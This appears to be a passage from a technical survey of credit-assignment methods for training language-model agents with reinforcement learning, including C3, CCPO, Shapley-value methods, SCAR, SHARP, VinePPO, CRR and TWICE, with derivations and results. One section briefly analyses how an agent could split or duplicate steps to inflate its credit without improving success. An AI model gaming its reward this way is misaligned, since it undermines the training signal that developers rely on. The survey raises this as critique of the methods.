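Suppose F saves the filtered orders as a new table, "orders_2025", and C takes the median of that table. Without F, the table doesn't exist and C fails with an error. The agent has neither a filtered table nor a median, so its chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and F's credit is 0.8. If F had overwritten the original table instead, its credit would have been 0.6. With F included, the agent's chance of success is 0.9 in both versions, so the extra 0.2 of credit comes only from C's dependence on the new table name.

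This can't happen with a true difference reward, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action. With frozen steps, the subtracted term does depend on it, since F's choice of table name affects the agent's next command, and that command is part of the run without F. The alignment proof therefore no longer applies.

In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (2000), Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer handled actions with later consequences by resetting the action along with everything it affects, which they call its effect set. This restores the alignment. In a single agent's run, however, almost everything after F is partly a response to F. If we reset all of it, the subtracted term depends only on what happened before F, and the difference reward becomes the ordinary reward minus a baseline.

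The alternative is to let the agent continue freely after the change. COMA's formula then simplifies. Only one action happens at step $t$, so there are no simultaneous actions to keep fixed. Past actions are part of the situation $s_t$, and the value $Q$ already averages over future ones. What remains is

$$Q(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_t)\, Q(s_t, a') = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

which is the ordinary advantage of the step. COMA's lead over the $Q - V$ critic in StarCraft therefore can't carry over to a single agent's steps, because the two methods are identical there.

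Comparing the step with a fixed default, such as doing nothing, also produces the advantage plus a constant, as long as the agent carries on freely:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_t, c) = A(s_t, a_t) + \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t, c)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the same for every action available to the agent at that point, so it acts as a baseline. In the previous section, the default of printing ten rows led to success 60% of the time. Measured against this default, filtering gets a credit of 0.2 and not filtering gets −0.3. Measured against the agent's own average, the credits are 0.25 and −0.25. Training pushes the agent towards filtering equally strongly on average in both cases, but someone trying to explain the run would draw different conclusions from the two pairs of credits.

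### C3 compares messages from the same point

*Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates this advantage for language models without a critic. Its method, C3, trains two agents: a Reasoner that writes a plan, and an Actor that uses the plan to write an answer or a program. An automatic check then scores the result. Both agents use the same model with different prompts, so they could equally be two steps by one agent.

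C3 assigns credit to a message as follows:

1. It saves a frozen copy of the model and runs the pair, recording the situation before each message.
2. It returns to a recorded situation and has the frozen copy write several alternative messages there.
3. It lets the frozen copy finish the task after each alternative, sometimes more than once, and averages the scores.
4. It subtracts the average score of the other alternatives from each message's own average.

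If every alternative gets the same number of replays, the credit for message $j$ is

$$A_j = \bar{R}_j - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \bar{R}_k$$

where $N$ is the number of alternatives and $\bar{R}_j$ is the average score after message $j$. Suppose the Actor writes four answers to the same plan, and two are correct. Each correct answer gets 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and each wrong one gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. Chen and colleagues call the subtracted term a leave-one-out baseline, but it only leaves a message out of the average. C3 never removes a message from the run, so its credit is not the leave-one-out credit from the order-value table.

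They compared C3 with MAPPO and with MAGRPO, a multi-agent version of GRPO, allowing each method eight scored answers per task in each update. The other methods used these for eight complete runs. C3 sampled two plans and four answers to each. Chen and colleagues have since substantially revised and retitled the paper. These are the results from the March 2026 version, as percentages of tasks solved, averaged over five training runs:

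| Model and test | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 63.8 | 64.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 85.2 | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, MBPP+ | 5.4 | 6.4 | 8.0 |

MATH500 and GSM8K are sets of maths problems, and MBPP+ is a set of short programming problems. C3's gain of 8.3 points over MAGRPO on MATH500 is large, but its other gains are at most about 2 points, and the smaller model did slightly worse with C3 on MATH500.

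It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from more accurate credit. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.27 between the credits and estimates of the true advantage, which was higher than for the other methods but still low. When they replaced the replays with complete new runs, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 86.5%, while the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.273 to 0.258.

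Another of their ablations includes each message's own score in the average it is compared with. Accuracy fell to 89.2%, and they take this as evidence for leaving the score out. With equal numbers of replays, though, this change only multiplies every credit by $(N-1)/N$, so the messages keep the same order. The drop may come from smaller updates or variation between training runs.

### CCPO removes a whole role

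CCPO, the method of Li, Tian and colleagues, is closer to the original difference reward. It also trains a pair, a Thinker that writes out some reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. To find out what the Thinker contributed, CCPO removes its message and has the Solver answer the question alone:

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

The Thinker gets 1 if the pair was right and the Solver alone was wrong, −1 if the pair was wrong and the Solver alone was right, and 0 if both attempts had the same result. CCPO then rescales these scores using running averages, limits extreme values, and compares the attempts at each question with one another, as GRPO does.

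Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so CCPO rewards it for a mixture of its joint and solo results instead. The weight on the joint result is meant to rise when the Thinker has been helpful:

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu_\Delta / \sigma_\Delta}}$$

where $\mu_\Delta$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the Thinker's contribution. In practice, this weight may hardly move. If the Thinker raises accuracy by 5 percentage points and $\sigma_\Delta$ is 0.5, $g$ is 0.52, compared with 0.5 for a Thinker that makes no difference.

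Li, Tian and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result doesn't bias the Thinker's gradient, because the Solver produces that result without seeing the Thinker's message. Before the rescaling, then, the Thinker's expected gradient is the same as with the shared reward. On average, neither method reinforces a Thinker that contributes nothing, just as GRPO doesn't reinforce P. CCPO can therefore improve on the shared reward here only by making the gradient less noisy.

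Subtracting the Solver's solo result probably does not reduce the noise in the credit. The CCPO paper proves that the noise falls under a certain condition, but the proof compares CCPO with a reward that has no baseline. GRPO already subtracts the average result for each question, which accounts for the question's difficulty. Once difficulty is accounted for, the joint and solo attempts are independent, so subtracting a solo result adds that attempt's random variation to the credit. On a question that the pair answers correctly 80% of the time and the Solver alone 70%, the variance rises from 0.16 to 0.37. If CCPO improves training, the more likely reason is the rescaling, which gives some questions more weight than others, or the Solver's different reward.

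CCPO beat the shared reward on most of the maths tests but lost on some. Li, Tian and colleagues ran each experiment once and did not adjust for CCPO's extra computation. To check that the Solver was using the Thinker's messages, they removed the Thinker after training. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from 77.6% to 76.0% with the 7-billion version, and from 53.4% to 52.0% with Llama3.1-8B. The messages were therefore useful, but the Solver didn't need them most of the time.

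The March 2026 version of the paper also applied CCPO to three agents that answer separately and then vote. The current version leaves this out and adds a method in which the agents grade themselves and each other. Voting suits difference rewards better because the agents don't see each other's answers. CCPO can remove one vote and recount the rest without generating new text. The other votes are the same in both counts, so their noise cancels.

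Voting brings back the problem of overdetermination, since three agents that all vote for the right answer each get zero credit. An agent that votes for a wrong answer against two correct votes also gets zero.

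## Shapley values for steps that depend on one another

When three agents all vote for the right answer, leave-one-out credit gives each of them zero. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings, also counts what each member adds when some of the others are missing. If the members join one at a time in a random order, a member's Shapley value is the average amount by which the result improves when that member joins. Each of the three voters gets a third of the credit.

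For the steps of a run, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{all orders}} \big[v(S + i) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, which can join in $n!$ orders. In each order, the *coalition* $S$ is the group of steps that join before step $i$, and $S + i$ is that group plus step $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the chance of success with only the steps in $S$.

In the order-value run, P never adds anything, so only the order of F and C matters:

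| Order of joining | F adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|
| F, then C | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C, then F | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The Shapley values are 0.35 for F, 0.45 for C and 0 for P, which add up to the 0.8 that the steps are worth together. They split the joint benefit of 0.5 evenly between F and C. The leave-one-out credits of 0.6 for F and 0.7 for C each include the whole joint benefit, because they measure what each step adds when it joins last.

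Four axioms determine the formula:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to the value of all the steps minus the value of none, which is 0.9 − 0.1 here.
- *Symmetry*: two steps that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- *Null player*: a step that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if the reward is the sum of two scores, a step's credit is the sum of its credits for the two scores.

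The first three would also allow other rules, such as splitting the 0.8 equally between F and C, but additivity excludes those. Additivity also makes Shapley values easier to estimate. A chance of success is an average over many runs, so noisy credits from individual runs average out to the right values.

### A second filter

Suppose the agent filters the table twice, and the second filter, F2, does exactly the same as F. Removing either one makes no difference:

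| Step | Leave-one-out credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0.133 |
| F2 | 0 | 0.133 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.533 |
| P | 0 | 0 |

A filter adds something only if it joins before the other filter. C adds 0.2 if it joins before both filters, which happens in a third of the orders, and 0.7 otherwise. The credits still sum to 0.8, and both filters now get some credit.

However, C's credit has risen from 0.45 to 0.533, although C is the same command with the same effect.

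### What it means to leave steps out

The formula treats steps as players who can join in any order, but in a real run steps happen in one order and later ones build on earlier ones. Computing $v(S)$ for C alone therefore requires deciding what happens in a run that contains C but not F.

The simplest option is to rerun the remaining commands exactly as the agent wrote them, as in the order-value example, but the credits then depend on details of the commands. In the previous section's variant, F saved the filtered orders as a new table, and C failed without that table. C alone is worth nothing in this variant, and the Shapley values become 0.45 for F and 0.35 for C. The choice of table name moved 0.1 of credit from C to F, even though the agent did the same work in both versions.

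Another option is to let the remaining agents adapt when others are removed. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for teams of language-model agents, but the work is theoretical and has no experiments. To find out how a team does without some of its members, the method replays the recorded messages up to the first turn of a missing agent. The remaining agents then write new messages, while the missing ones do nothing or follow a fixed reference model.

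This avoids commands that make no sense, but $v(S)$ now measures what the remaining agents could have achieved without the others, which may differ from what their recorded messages contributed. That is a reasonable way to compare whole agents. It works less well for the steps of a single agent, because an agent that has lost its filtering step may redo the filtering as part of a later step.

A third option is to keep every step but have the agent choose some of its actions again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that does this to find which step made an agent fail. A coalition is the set of steps that keep their recorded actions, and the agent chooses again at all the others. A step's credit therefore measures how much the agent's recorded choice mattered, compared with what it usually does at that step.

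### Sampling the orders

A run with $n$ steps has $2^n$ coalitions, which is 8 for the order-value run, about a million for 20 steps, and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 64 steps. Nobody can evaluate them all for a long run, so Shah samples random orders and averages what each step adds. Shah also pairs each order with its reverse, which reduces the noise. For F and C, a single pair would cover both possible orders.

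With 20 steps, 100 orders and ten reruns for each coalition, explaining one trajectory would still take about 20,000 reruns. Some estimators use fewer reruns by stopping partway through an order once the remaining steps seem unlikely to matter. Shah avoids stopping early because doing so could miss a decisive step near the end.

To test the estimator, Shah built an artificial three-step process with a known answer. The outcome is bad only if the first two steps both go wrong, and the third step has no effect. A redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time, so the chance of a bad outcome is 1 with both recorded mistakes in place, 0.3 with one of them and 0.09 with neither. Whichever recorded mistake is added first raises the chance by 0.21, and the other raises it by 0.7. Averaging over the two orders gives each an exact Shapley value of 0.455. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two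 steps and about 0 for the third.

Shah also reports that the estimates add up to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91. The total would come out right even if the sampled orders favoured one step, because the contributions in any order add up to the difference between keeping all the steps and keeping none. The nearly equal split is better evidence that the estimates are accurate, though it comes from a made-up process with only three steps.

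The same tool has a method that uses less compute and tests one step at a time. It keeps everything before the step, redraws the step, and lets the agent continue. In the artificial process, redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the first step gets an effect of 0.91. The second gets 0.7, and the two add up to 1.61, so Shah doesn't treat these effects as shares. Instead, the tool picks the latest step whose effect clearly differs from zero, which is the last point where a different choice could have saved the run. Here it would pick the second step, although both mistakes were equally responsible.

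### Counterfactual Shapley credit

Thousands of reruns may be reasonable for explaining one failure, but not for each of the many runs used in training. Li and colleagues adapted the Shapley value to training with a method that can work with a single altered run per trajectory.

The method starts by drawing a *mask*, which marks some steps for replacement. It then goes through the run from the beginning:

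1. At a marked step, it draws an action from a baseline policy. In training, this is the agent's own policy.
2. At an unmarked step, it uses the recorded action if the situation is the same as in the recording.
3. If the situation has changed, the agent chooses a new action.

This rule solves the problem of steps that make no sense without earlier ones, because the method never forces the agent to repeat a recorded action in a new situation. The value of a mask is the original run's reward minus the altered run's reward.

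The skill-and-luck game from the first section shows how the credits come out. Take a version with two moves, a player who picks each move at random, and a coin that lands as soon as the player enters the luck branch. Suppose the player chose skill and then made the winning move. The expected reward is then

- 1 if we keep both moves,
- 0.75 if we redraw only the first, because half the time it comes out the same and the recorded last move wins again, and otherwise the coin decides,
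- 0.5 if we redraw only the last,
- 0.5 if we redraw both.

The first move's credit is the average of 1 − 0.75 and 0.5 − 0.5, and the last move's is the average of 1 − 0.5 and 0.75 − 0.5. The same calculation for a player who won on the luck branch gives the second row:

| Winning run | First move | Last move |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck branch | 0.25 | 0 |

The last move correctly gets zero credit on the luck branch. Li and colleagues argue that the first move (first column) deserves more credit on the skill branch, and they report that their method gives it more. These numbers agree if we average the first move's credit on the luck branch over wins and losses, which gives zero. But in a run where the player won the coin flip, choosing luck gets twice as much credit as choosing skill.

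The last move's score of zero also depends on the coin landing before that move. If the coin landed afterward, changing the move would trigger a new flip, because the method doesn't reuse recorded random outcomes once an action differs. The move would then get credit in runs where the original flip was lucky and blame in the others, even though it had no effect.

### One altered run for all the steps

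A single mask provides some information about every step. Li and colleagues use this to estimate all the credits together:

$$\hat{\phi}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\kappa_t(z_m)}{Q(z_m)}\, f(z_m)$$

Here $M$ is the number of masks, $f(z_m)$ is the value of mask $z_m$, and $Q(z_m)$ is the probability of drawing it. The weight $\kappa_t$ is positive for steps that the mask replaces and negative for steps that it keeps. The sampling is more likely to draw masks that replace very few or nearly all of the steps, because those have the largest weights. For a run of $T$ steps, this method simulates about $MT$ steps, compared with $MT^2$ for estimating each credit separately.

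In most of the training experiments $M$ was 1, which makes the credits for individual steps very noisy. All the replaced steps in a mask share one weight and all the kept steps share another, so each run contains only two different credits. Suppose the mask for a successful order-value run replaces F and P, and the altered run fails. F and P would each get +1.24, and C would get −2.47. P's credit averages out to zero over many masks, but with a single mask it is the same as F's.

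### Whether the best policy stays the same

Li and colleagues also state that training on these credits leads to the same optimal policy as training on the reward. Their argument starts from efficiency, the property that the credits in a run add up to its reward minus the reward of a run with every action redrawn. The redrawn run does not depend on the recorded actions, so its reward acts as a baseline.

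This shows that the *total* credit can safely replace the reward. But the theorem is about giving each action its own credit, and the proof treats the two as equivalent. If we follow the replacement rule through, using the agent's own policy as the baseline, a step's average credit turns out to be

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_t \mid s_t, a_t] = c_t\, A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $c_t$ is the chance that the altered run reaches step $t$ in its original situation, if the mask replaces the steps that join before step $t$ in a random order. If the altered run arrives in a different situation, the recorded action plays no part, and the step earns nothing on average.

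Because $c_t$ is always positive, the credit still favours the right action in each situation, which preserves the optimal policy in small tasks where the agent can learn each situation separately. But in a language model, the same weights determine the actions in every situation, so shrinking the credit of some steps changes the steps' relative influence on those weights. The credit could shrink severely, because the situation includes the whole transcript and any earlier change alters it. If every redrawn action differed from the original, $c_t$ would be $1/t$, and the tenth step would get only a tenth of its advantage.

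### Results on small tasks

The experiments all use small simulated tasks with few possible actions. In the full skill-and-luck task, the agent makes about 100 moves, of which at most two matter. Without added noise, several existing methods matched or beat Li and colleagues' version of PPO. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method did best, and ordinary PPO and REINFORCE failed.

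In another task, only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in all 1,000 training runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. It needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but about half as many simulated steps, because each of its episodes includes an altered run as well as the original.

A third task is closer to an agent run in which every step has to be right, because the agent must make up to 25 correct choices in a row. It can stop at any point for a smaller reward. Every training run started with one successful example. Only the new method worked beyond 10 choices, but it needed a memory that replays the parts of past runs with the most credit. It also used 16 altered runs per episode, so it had no advantage in total simulation. Its performance fell on longer sequences because an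 altered run almost never gets every choice right.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that can return to earlier situations. They did not test it on language models.

### SCAR divides a reward among phrases

Shapley values take less computation when evaluating a coalition doesn't require running anything again. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train language models on human preferences. In this kind of training, a reward model gives a complete text one score, based on people's preferences in earlier comparisons. SCAR divides the score among the text's words, phrases or sentences. To evaluate a coalition, it replaces the missing parts with blank spaces and has the reward model score what remains.

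Even this would take too long for every combination of words. SCAR therefore uses *Owen values*, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. To calculate one word's credit, it includes each of the other phrases either completely or not at all. The number of evaluations then grows with the square of the number of parts instead of exponentially.

In one example, a model completes a film review by writing that some initially disturbing scenes contributed to a "powerful and moving story". SCAR gives "moving" a credit of +4.0 and gives negative credit to words in the part about disturbing scenes. An earlier method, which divided the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, gave much of the credit to the final full stop and could not give negative credit.

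The table shows the average reward-model scores on test prompts after training:

| Task | Reward only at the end | Reward spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The reward model supplied both the credits and these scores, so a separate judge provides better evidence that the texts improved. Language-model judges preferred SCAR's texts to those from the version with one final reward in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for helpful answers. Dividing the reward among single words was too slow to be worthwhile for summaries, but dividing it among phrases gave higher rewards than the alternatives for the same computing time.

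Replacing steps with blank spaces would work poorly for an agent's run. Blanking out F would be like deleting it only from the transcript, which gave it zero credit earlier. Cao and colleagues note that their method may not suit graders that only check a final answer, because they can't usefully score incomplete text.

The SCAR paper also states a theorem that its method preserves the optimal policy. The credits add up to the full reward, so the policy with the highest total is the same. But SCAR trains with PPO, which credits an action only with rewards that arrive from then on. Shapley values assign part of a later step's benefit to earlier steps, so PPO doesn't count that part toward the later step.

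This can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose that after F, the agent can take either step C or step D, and that D raises the chance of success by 0.5 with or without F. After F, C leads to success 90% of the time and D only 70%. But D's Shapley value is 0.5 and C's is 0.45, because the joint benefit of C and F is split between them. An agent that has already taken F and considers only future credit would choose D.

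### SHARP removes one worker at a time

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), takes its name from the Shapley value but calculates something simpler. It trains a planner that hands out subtasks and workers that carry them out using tools, all played by one model with different prompts. The credit of worker $m$ in run $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

where $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the run with that worker's contribution masked. This is leave-one-out credit, which covers only the orders in which the worker joins last. Two workers who find the same fact can therefore both get zero. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' positive credits. SHARP adds these credits to the outcome reward, along with a small bonus for valid tool calls.

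One of the paper's examples shows how much the credit depends on the grader. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported, correctly, that no formal parties existed yet, and the grader marked the final answer wrong. Without the worker, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which the grader marked right. The worker's credit was therefore −1. That accurately measures its effect on the score, but training on it would discourage sound research.

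With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.6 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for MATPO, a similar planner-and-worker method that gives every agent the same reward. The largest gain was on MuSiQue, from 47.0 to 50.8, but that test had only 200 questions. Computing credit for every worker roughly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The trained system used about 9% less text to answer a question.

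After training, 13.0% of the workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, so about 83% made no difference when SHARP removed them individually. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of the tool use may be redundant. Some of it probably is, but these numbers don't show how many workers the system could drop at once. Full Shapley values would help separate useless workers from those that duplicated useful work.

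### Splitting and duplicating steps

None of the four axioms defines what counts as one step. An agent can often do the same work in one command or in three, and the choice changes the credits. Game theorists call a similar problem *false-name manipulation*, in which one participant joins a game under several names.

| Change | Combined share before | Combined share after |
|---|---|---|
| Split one of two necessary steps into two necessary parts | 1/2 | 2/3 |
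| Duplicate one of two interchangeable steps | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Split F into two necessary parts | 0.35 | 0.433 |
| Duplicate F | 0.35 | 0.267 |

If all the steps are necessary, the last one to join gets all the credit. When there are two steps, splitting one in half raises the chance that part of it joins last from 1/2 to 2/3. If any one step is enough, the first to join gets all the credit, and duplicating a step raises its chance of being first in the same way.

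The last two rows follow from the joint benefit of F and C, which is 0.5 and goes to whichever step completes the combination. If the agent splits F into one command that converts the dates and another that selects the year, each useless without the other, C completes the combination only when it joins after both. This happens in a third of the orders instead of half. If the agent duplicates F instead, C only has to join after at least one copy, which happens in two thirds of the orders.

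Yang and colleagues state that duplicating another agent's work yields "near-zero marginal credit", and they say this protects against agents competing for credit. The claim about duplicates is true of leave-one-out credit, but a copy gets the same Shapley value as the original by the symmetry axiom. For example, the second filter gets 0.133, and a copy of one of two interchangeable steps gets a third of the total.

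Splitting and duplication don't change the total credit of a run, so an agent trained only on the total would gain nothing from them. They matter when each step is trained on its own share of the credit or on the credit still to come. For example, after F an agent could split C into two necessary commands and raise the remaining credit from 0.45 to 0.533 without making success more likely.

Owen values would prevent this if the method grouped the right steps. If F and its copies or parts form one group, the group gets 0.35 however many steps it contains. SCAR takes its groups from the grammar of a sentence. For tool calls, the method would have to detect that two differently worded commands do the same job, or that two commands are parts of a single command.

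## Estimating counterfactual credit by running the agent again

Shapley values require many altered versions of a run. The advantage requires only a comparison between the agent's action and an alternative in the same situation, and replay can measure this directly. One replay of step F in the order-value run goes like this:

1. Restore the situation just before F, including both the conversation and the unfiltered table.
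2. Execute F in one copy and an alternative action in another. The alternative might take the median of the whole table.
3. Let the same frozen copy of the agent finish both branches.
4. Subtract the alternative branch's reward from the reward of the branch with F.

If the branch with F ends in a correct answer and the branch without F does not, F's credit is 1 − 0 = 1. The original run can serve as the branch with F, which saves about half the work.

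With a pass-or-fail reward, a single replay can only give 1, 0 or −1. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds 80% of the time after filtering and 55% of the time after a fresh draw from its policy. So 36% of replays give 1, 11% give −1, and the rest give 0. The average is 0.25, which is F's advantage, but no single replay gives a value close to it.

### How many replays it takes

Most steps matter less than F. Suppose an action leads to success 55% of the time and the alternative 45%, so the effect is 0.1. If the two branches run independently, one pair has the right sign 30% of the time, the wrong sign 20% of the time, and ties otherwise. The variance of the difference is 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495, and averaging $J$ pairs divides it by $J$. For the average to have the right sign 95% of the time, the effect has to be 1.645 times the standard error, which gives

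$$J \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.495}{0.1^2} \approx 134$$

An effect half as large needs four times as many pairs, or about 540.

Each pair after the first needs two new continuations, and a continuation from a typical step is about half as long as the run. Measuring every step of one 64-turn run with 134 pairs per step would therefore take about as much computation as 8,500 complete runs.

Training methods don't do this. Like GRPO, they rely on errors cancelling over many runs, so replay is worth using in training only if its credit estimates are less noisy than GRPO's by enough to justify the extra computation.

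### VinePPO and CRR

An early replay method for language models came from Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*. They trained models on maths problems, where returning to an earlier point only requires feeding the text so far back into the model. From each point between two reasoning steps, the model finishes the solution $K$ times, and the share of correct solutions estimates the value $V$ of that point. A step's credit is the change in value across it:

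$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

VinePPO doesn't need to choose an alternative action, because the continuations from before the step already include the actions the model usually takes there. Applied to P with $K$ = 4, it would be estimating a success rate of 0.9 both before and after the step. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.15, so P's credit would average zero but would typically be off by about 0.2.

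Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's critics were barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps, and that most reasoning steps hardly changed the probability of a correct solution. VinePPO reached the peak accuracy of PPO and other baselines in as little as a third of the time, even though each update took longer.

Agents with tools need more than the text restored. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, train agents to fix bugs and restore the project's files along with the conversation. Their method, CRR, picks up to four steps in each attempt, samples one different action at each, and lets the agent finish once from there. The credit for a chosen step is

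$$R(\tau) - R(\tilde{\tau}_t)$$

where $\tau$ is the original attempt and $\tilde{\tau}_t$ is the branch with the different action. The other steps keep their credit from GRPO. CRR prefers steps where the agent was unsure what to do, with a bonus for actions that change something. File edits get the largest bonus and reading a file gets none.

Qwen3-14B solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on the first try when trained with CRR, compared with 36.4% when trained with GRPO. CRR training took 321 processor-hours, while GRPO took 188. Training with GRPO for as long as CRR raised its score to only 36.7%, so the extra training time doesn't explain the gain.

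It is less obvious why CRR should do better. If the alternative doesn't depend on the agent's action, CRR only replaces GRPO's baseline with another, so it can help only by reducing noise. CRR's baseline is the result of a single run, which is much noisier than GRPO's average over eight attempts but starts from the situation the agent faced at that step.

Li, Wang and colleagues derive the condition under which CRR's credit is less noisy than GRPO's. If we ignore the small amount of noise in GRPO's average, the situation before the step must account for more than half of the variation in outcomes. This can't be true at the start of a task, when every attempt is in the same situation. It is more plausible late in a run, when the agent has either found the bug or missed it.

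### Giving both branches the same luck

The noise in a replay comes from everything that happens after the step. Suppose we replay P against answering immediately, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time either way. Two independent branches will still disagree in 18% of replays, and each disagreement gives P a credit of 1 or −1 even though P doesn't change the success rate.

TWICE is the method behind the shared random numbers that Surio and colleagues use to reduce this noise. It relies on a standard way of sampling from a language model. For each token, the sampler adds a random number to the score of every candidate and picks the highest total:

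$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v\,[\ell(v) + \xi(v)]$$

Here $\ell(v)$ is the model's score for candidate $v$. If the random numbers $\xi(v)$ come from a Gumbel distribution, each candidate is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it.

TWICE labels the random numbers by turn, line and position within the line, and draws new ones only for the alternative action. Since the labels restart with each turn and line, later lines still use the same random numbers in both branches, even if the alternative action is a few words longer. If P makes no difference, the two branches will usually end in the same answer and tie.

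As noted earlier, sharing the random numbers doesn't bias the credit. Each branch on its own is still an ordinary run by the agent, because no random number appears twice within it. The average difference between two rewards is the difference between their averages, whether or not the rewards are related. The relationship only affects the variance:

$$\text{Var}(U - U') = (1 - \rho)\,\big[\text{Var}(U) + \text{Var}(U')\big]$$

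where $U$ and $U'$ are the rewards of the two branches and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Surio and colleagues measured an average $\rho$ of 0.57, which cuts the variance to 43%. With that correlation, the 134 pairs in the earlier calculation fall to about 58.

In the best case, the worse action would never come out ahead. With an effect of 0.1, the better action would then win 10% of pairs and tie the rest. If we choose at random when every pair ties, 22 pairs are enough to identify the better action with 95% accuracy. An effect of 0.05 would need 45 pairs, so halving the effect only about doubles the number of pairs.

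In training, though, TWICE usually uses one pair per step. With one pair, shared luck doesn't improve the chance of getting the sign right if we toss a coin for ties. The right sign always appears 10 percentage points more often than the wrong one, however the branches are related, so the accuracy is 55%. But shared luck does replace many of the random credits of 1 and −1 with harmless ties.

Surio and colleagues estimated the advantage of 1,036 search-agent decisions with 128 reruns each. Among decisions with an estimated advantage of at least 0.05 in either direction, CRR's credit had the wrong sign 21.7% of the time and TWICE's 6.9%. But zero credit doesn't count as a wrong sign, so a method that gave every step zero credit would score 0% on this measure. The correlation between credit and estimated advantage is more informative, because a method can't raise it by assigning zeros. It was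 0.72 for TWICE and 0.51 for VinePPO.

The trained agents also did better. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks, and the number of tokens each method generated per update.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Tokens relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 42.0 | 1.0 |
| GRPO with twice as many attempts | 38.1 | 42.7 | 2.0 |
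| CRR | 40.3 | 44.3 | 1.7 |
| VinePPO | 40.8 | 44.8 | 3.2 |
| AT²PO | 41.0 | 44.8 | 1.0 |
| TWICE | 42.7 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

AT²PO is a tree method, in which several attempts share their opening steps and then branch, and it compares branches that start from the same point. It beat CRR on both models while generating 40% fewer tokens, and matched or beat VinePPO with less than a third of the tokens. Plain replay therefore uses computation inefficiently on these tasks, even though it measures the right quantity.

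Shared luck accounts for only part of TWICE's lead over GRPO. With independent luck in the two branches and everything else unchanged, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 41.2, which is 1.5 points below the full method and 3.8 above GRPO.

Some of the remaining gain comes from choosing which steps to replay. TWICE predicts how likely the two branches are to disagree, and replays a step with probability proportional to the square root of that likelihood divided by the cost. It rarely replays steps from questions that the agent always or never gets right. When it replayed steps uniformly, the score fell to 41.9.

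TWICE can also discourage unnecessary steps if they are penalized. In one experiment, Surio and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the reward for every search. The agent went from 2.41 searches per question to 1.92, while its average reward on the HotpotQA benchmark rose from 34.9 to 44.3 on a scale of 100. An alternative branch that answers one search earlier and is still correct shows that the search wasn't worth the penalty.

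The benefit of sharing may shrink in longer runs. Suppose the two branches' token probabilities differ at each position by 0.001 in total variation, a measure of the gap between two distributions. The paper's bound then guarantees an 82% chance that the branches stay identical for 100 tokens, but the guarantee falls to 14% for 1,000 tokens. The experiments allowed at most eight searches per question, while many agent runs take dozens of turns.

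### Predicting every credit and replaying a few

A step that TWICE doesn't replay keeps only the credit that GRPO gave the whole attempt. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with predictions. Its method is PCCC-RL, which an earlier version of the paper, under a different title, called CVT-RL.

PCCC-RL trains a small network on earlier replays to predict the credit $d_t$ of every step. It then replays each step with a known probability $q_t$ and corrects the prediction:

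$$\hat{\Delta}_t = d_t + \frac{S_t}{q_t}(D_t - d_t)$$

$D_t$ is the difference between the rewards of the two branches, and $S_t$ is 1 if the method replays the step and 0 otherwise.

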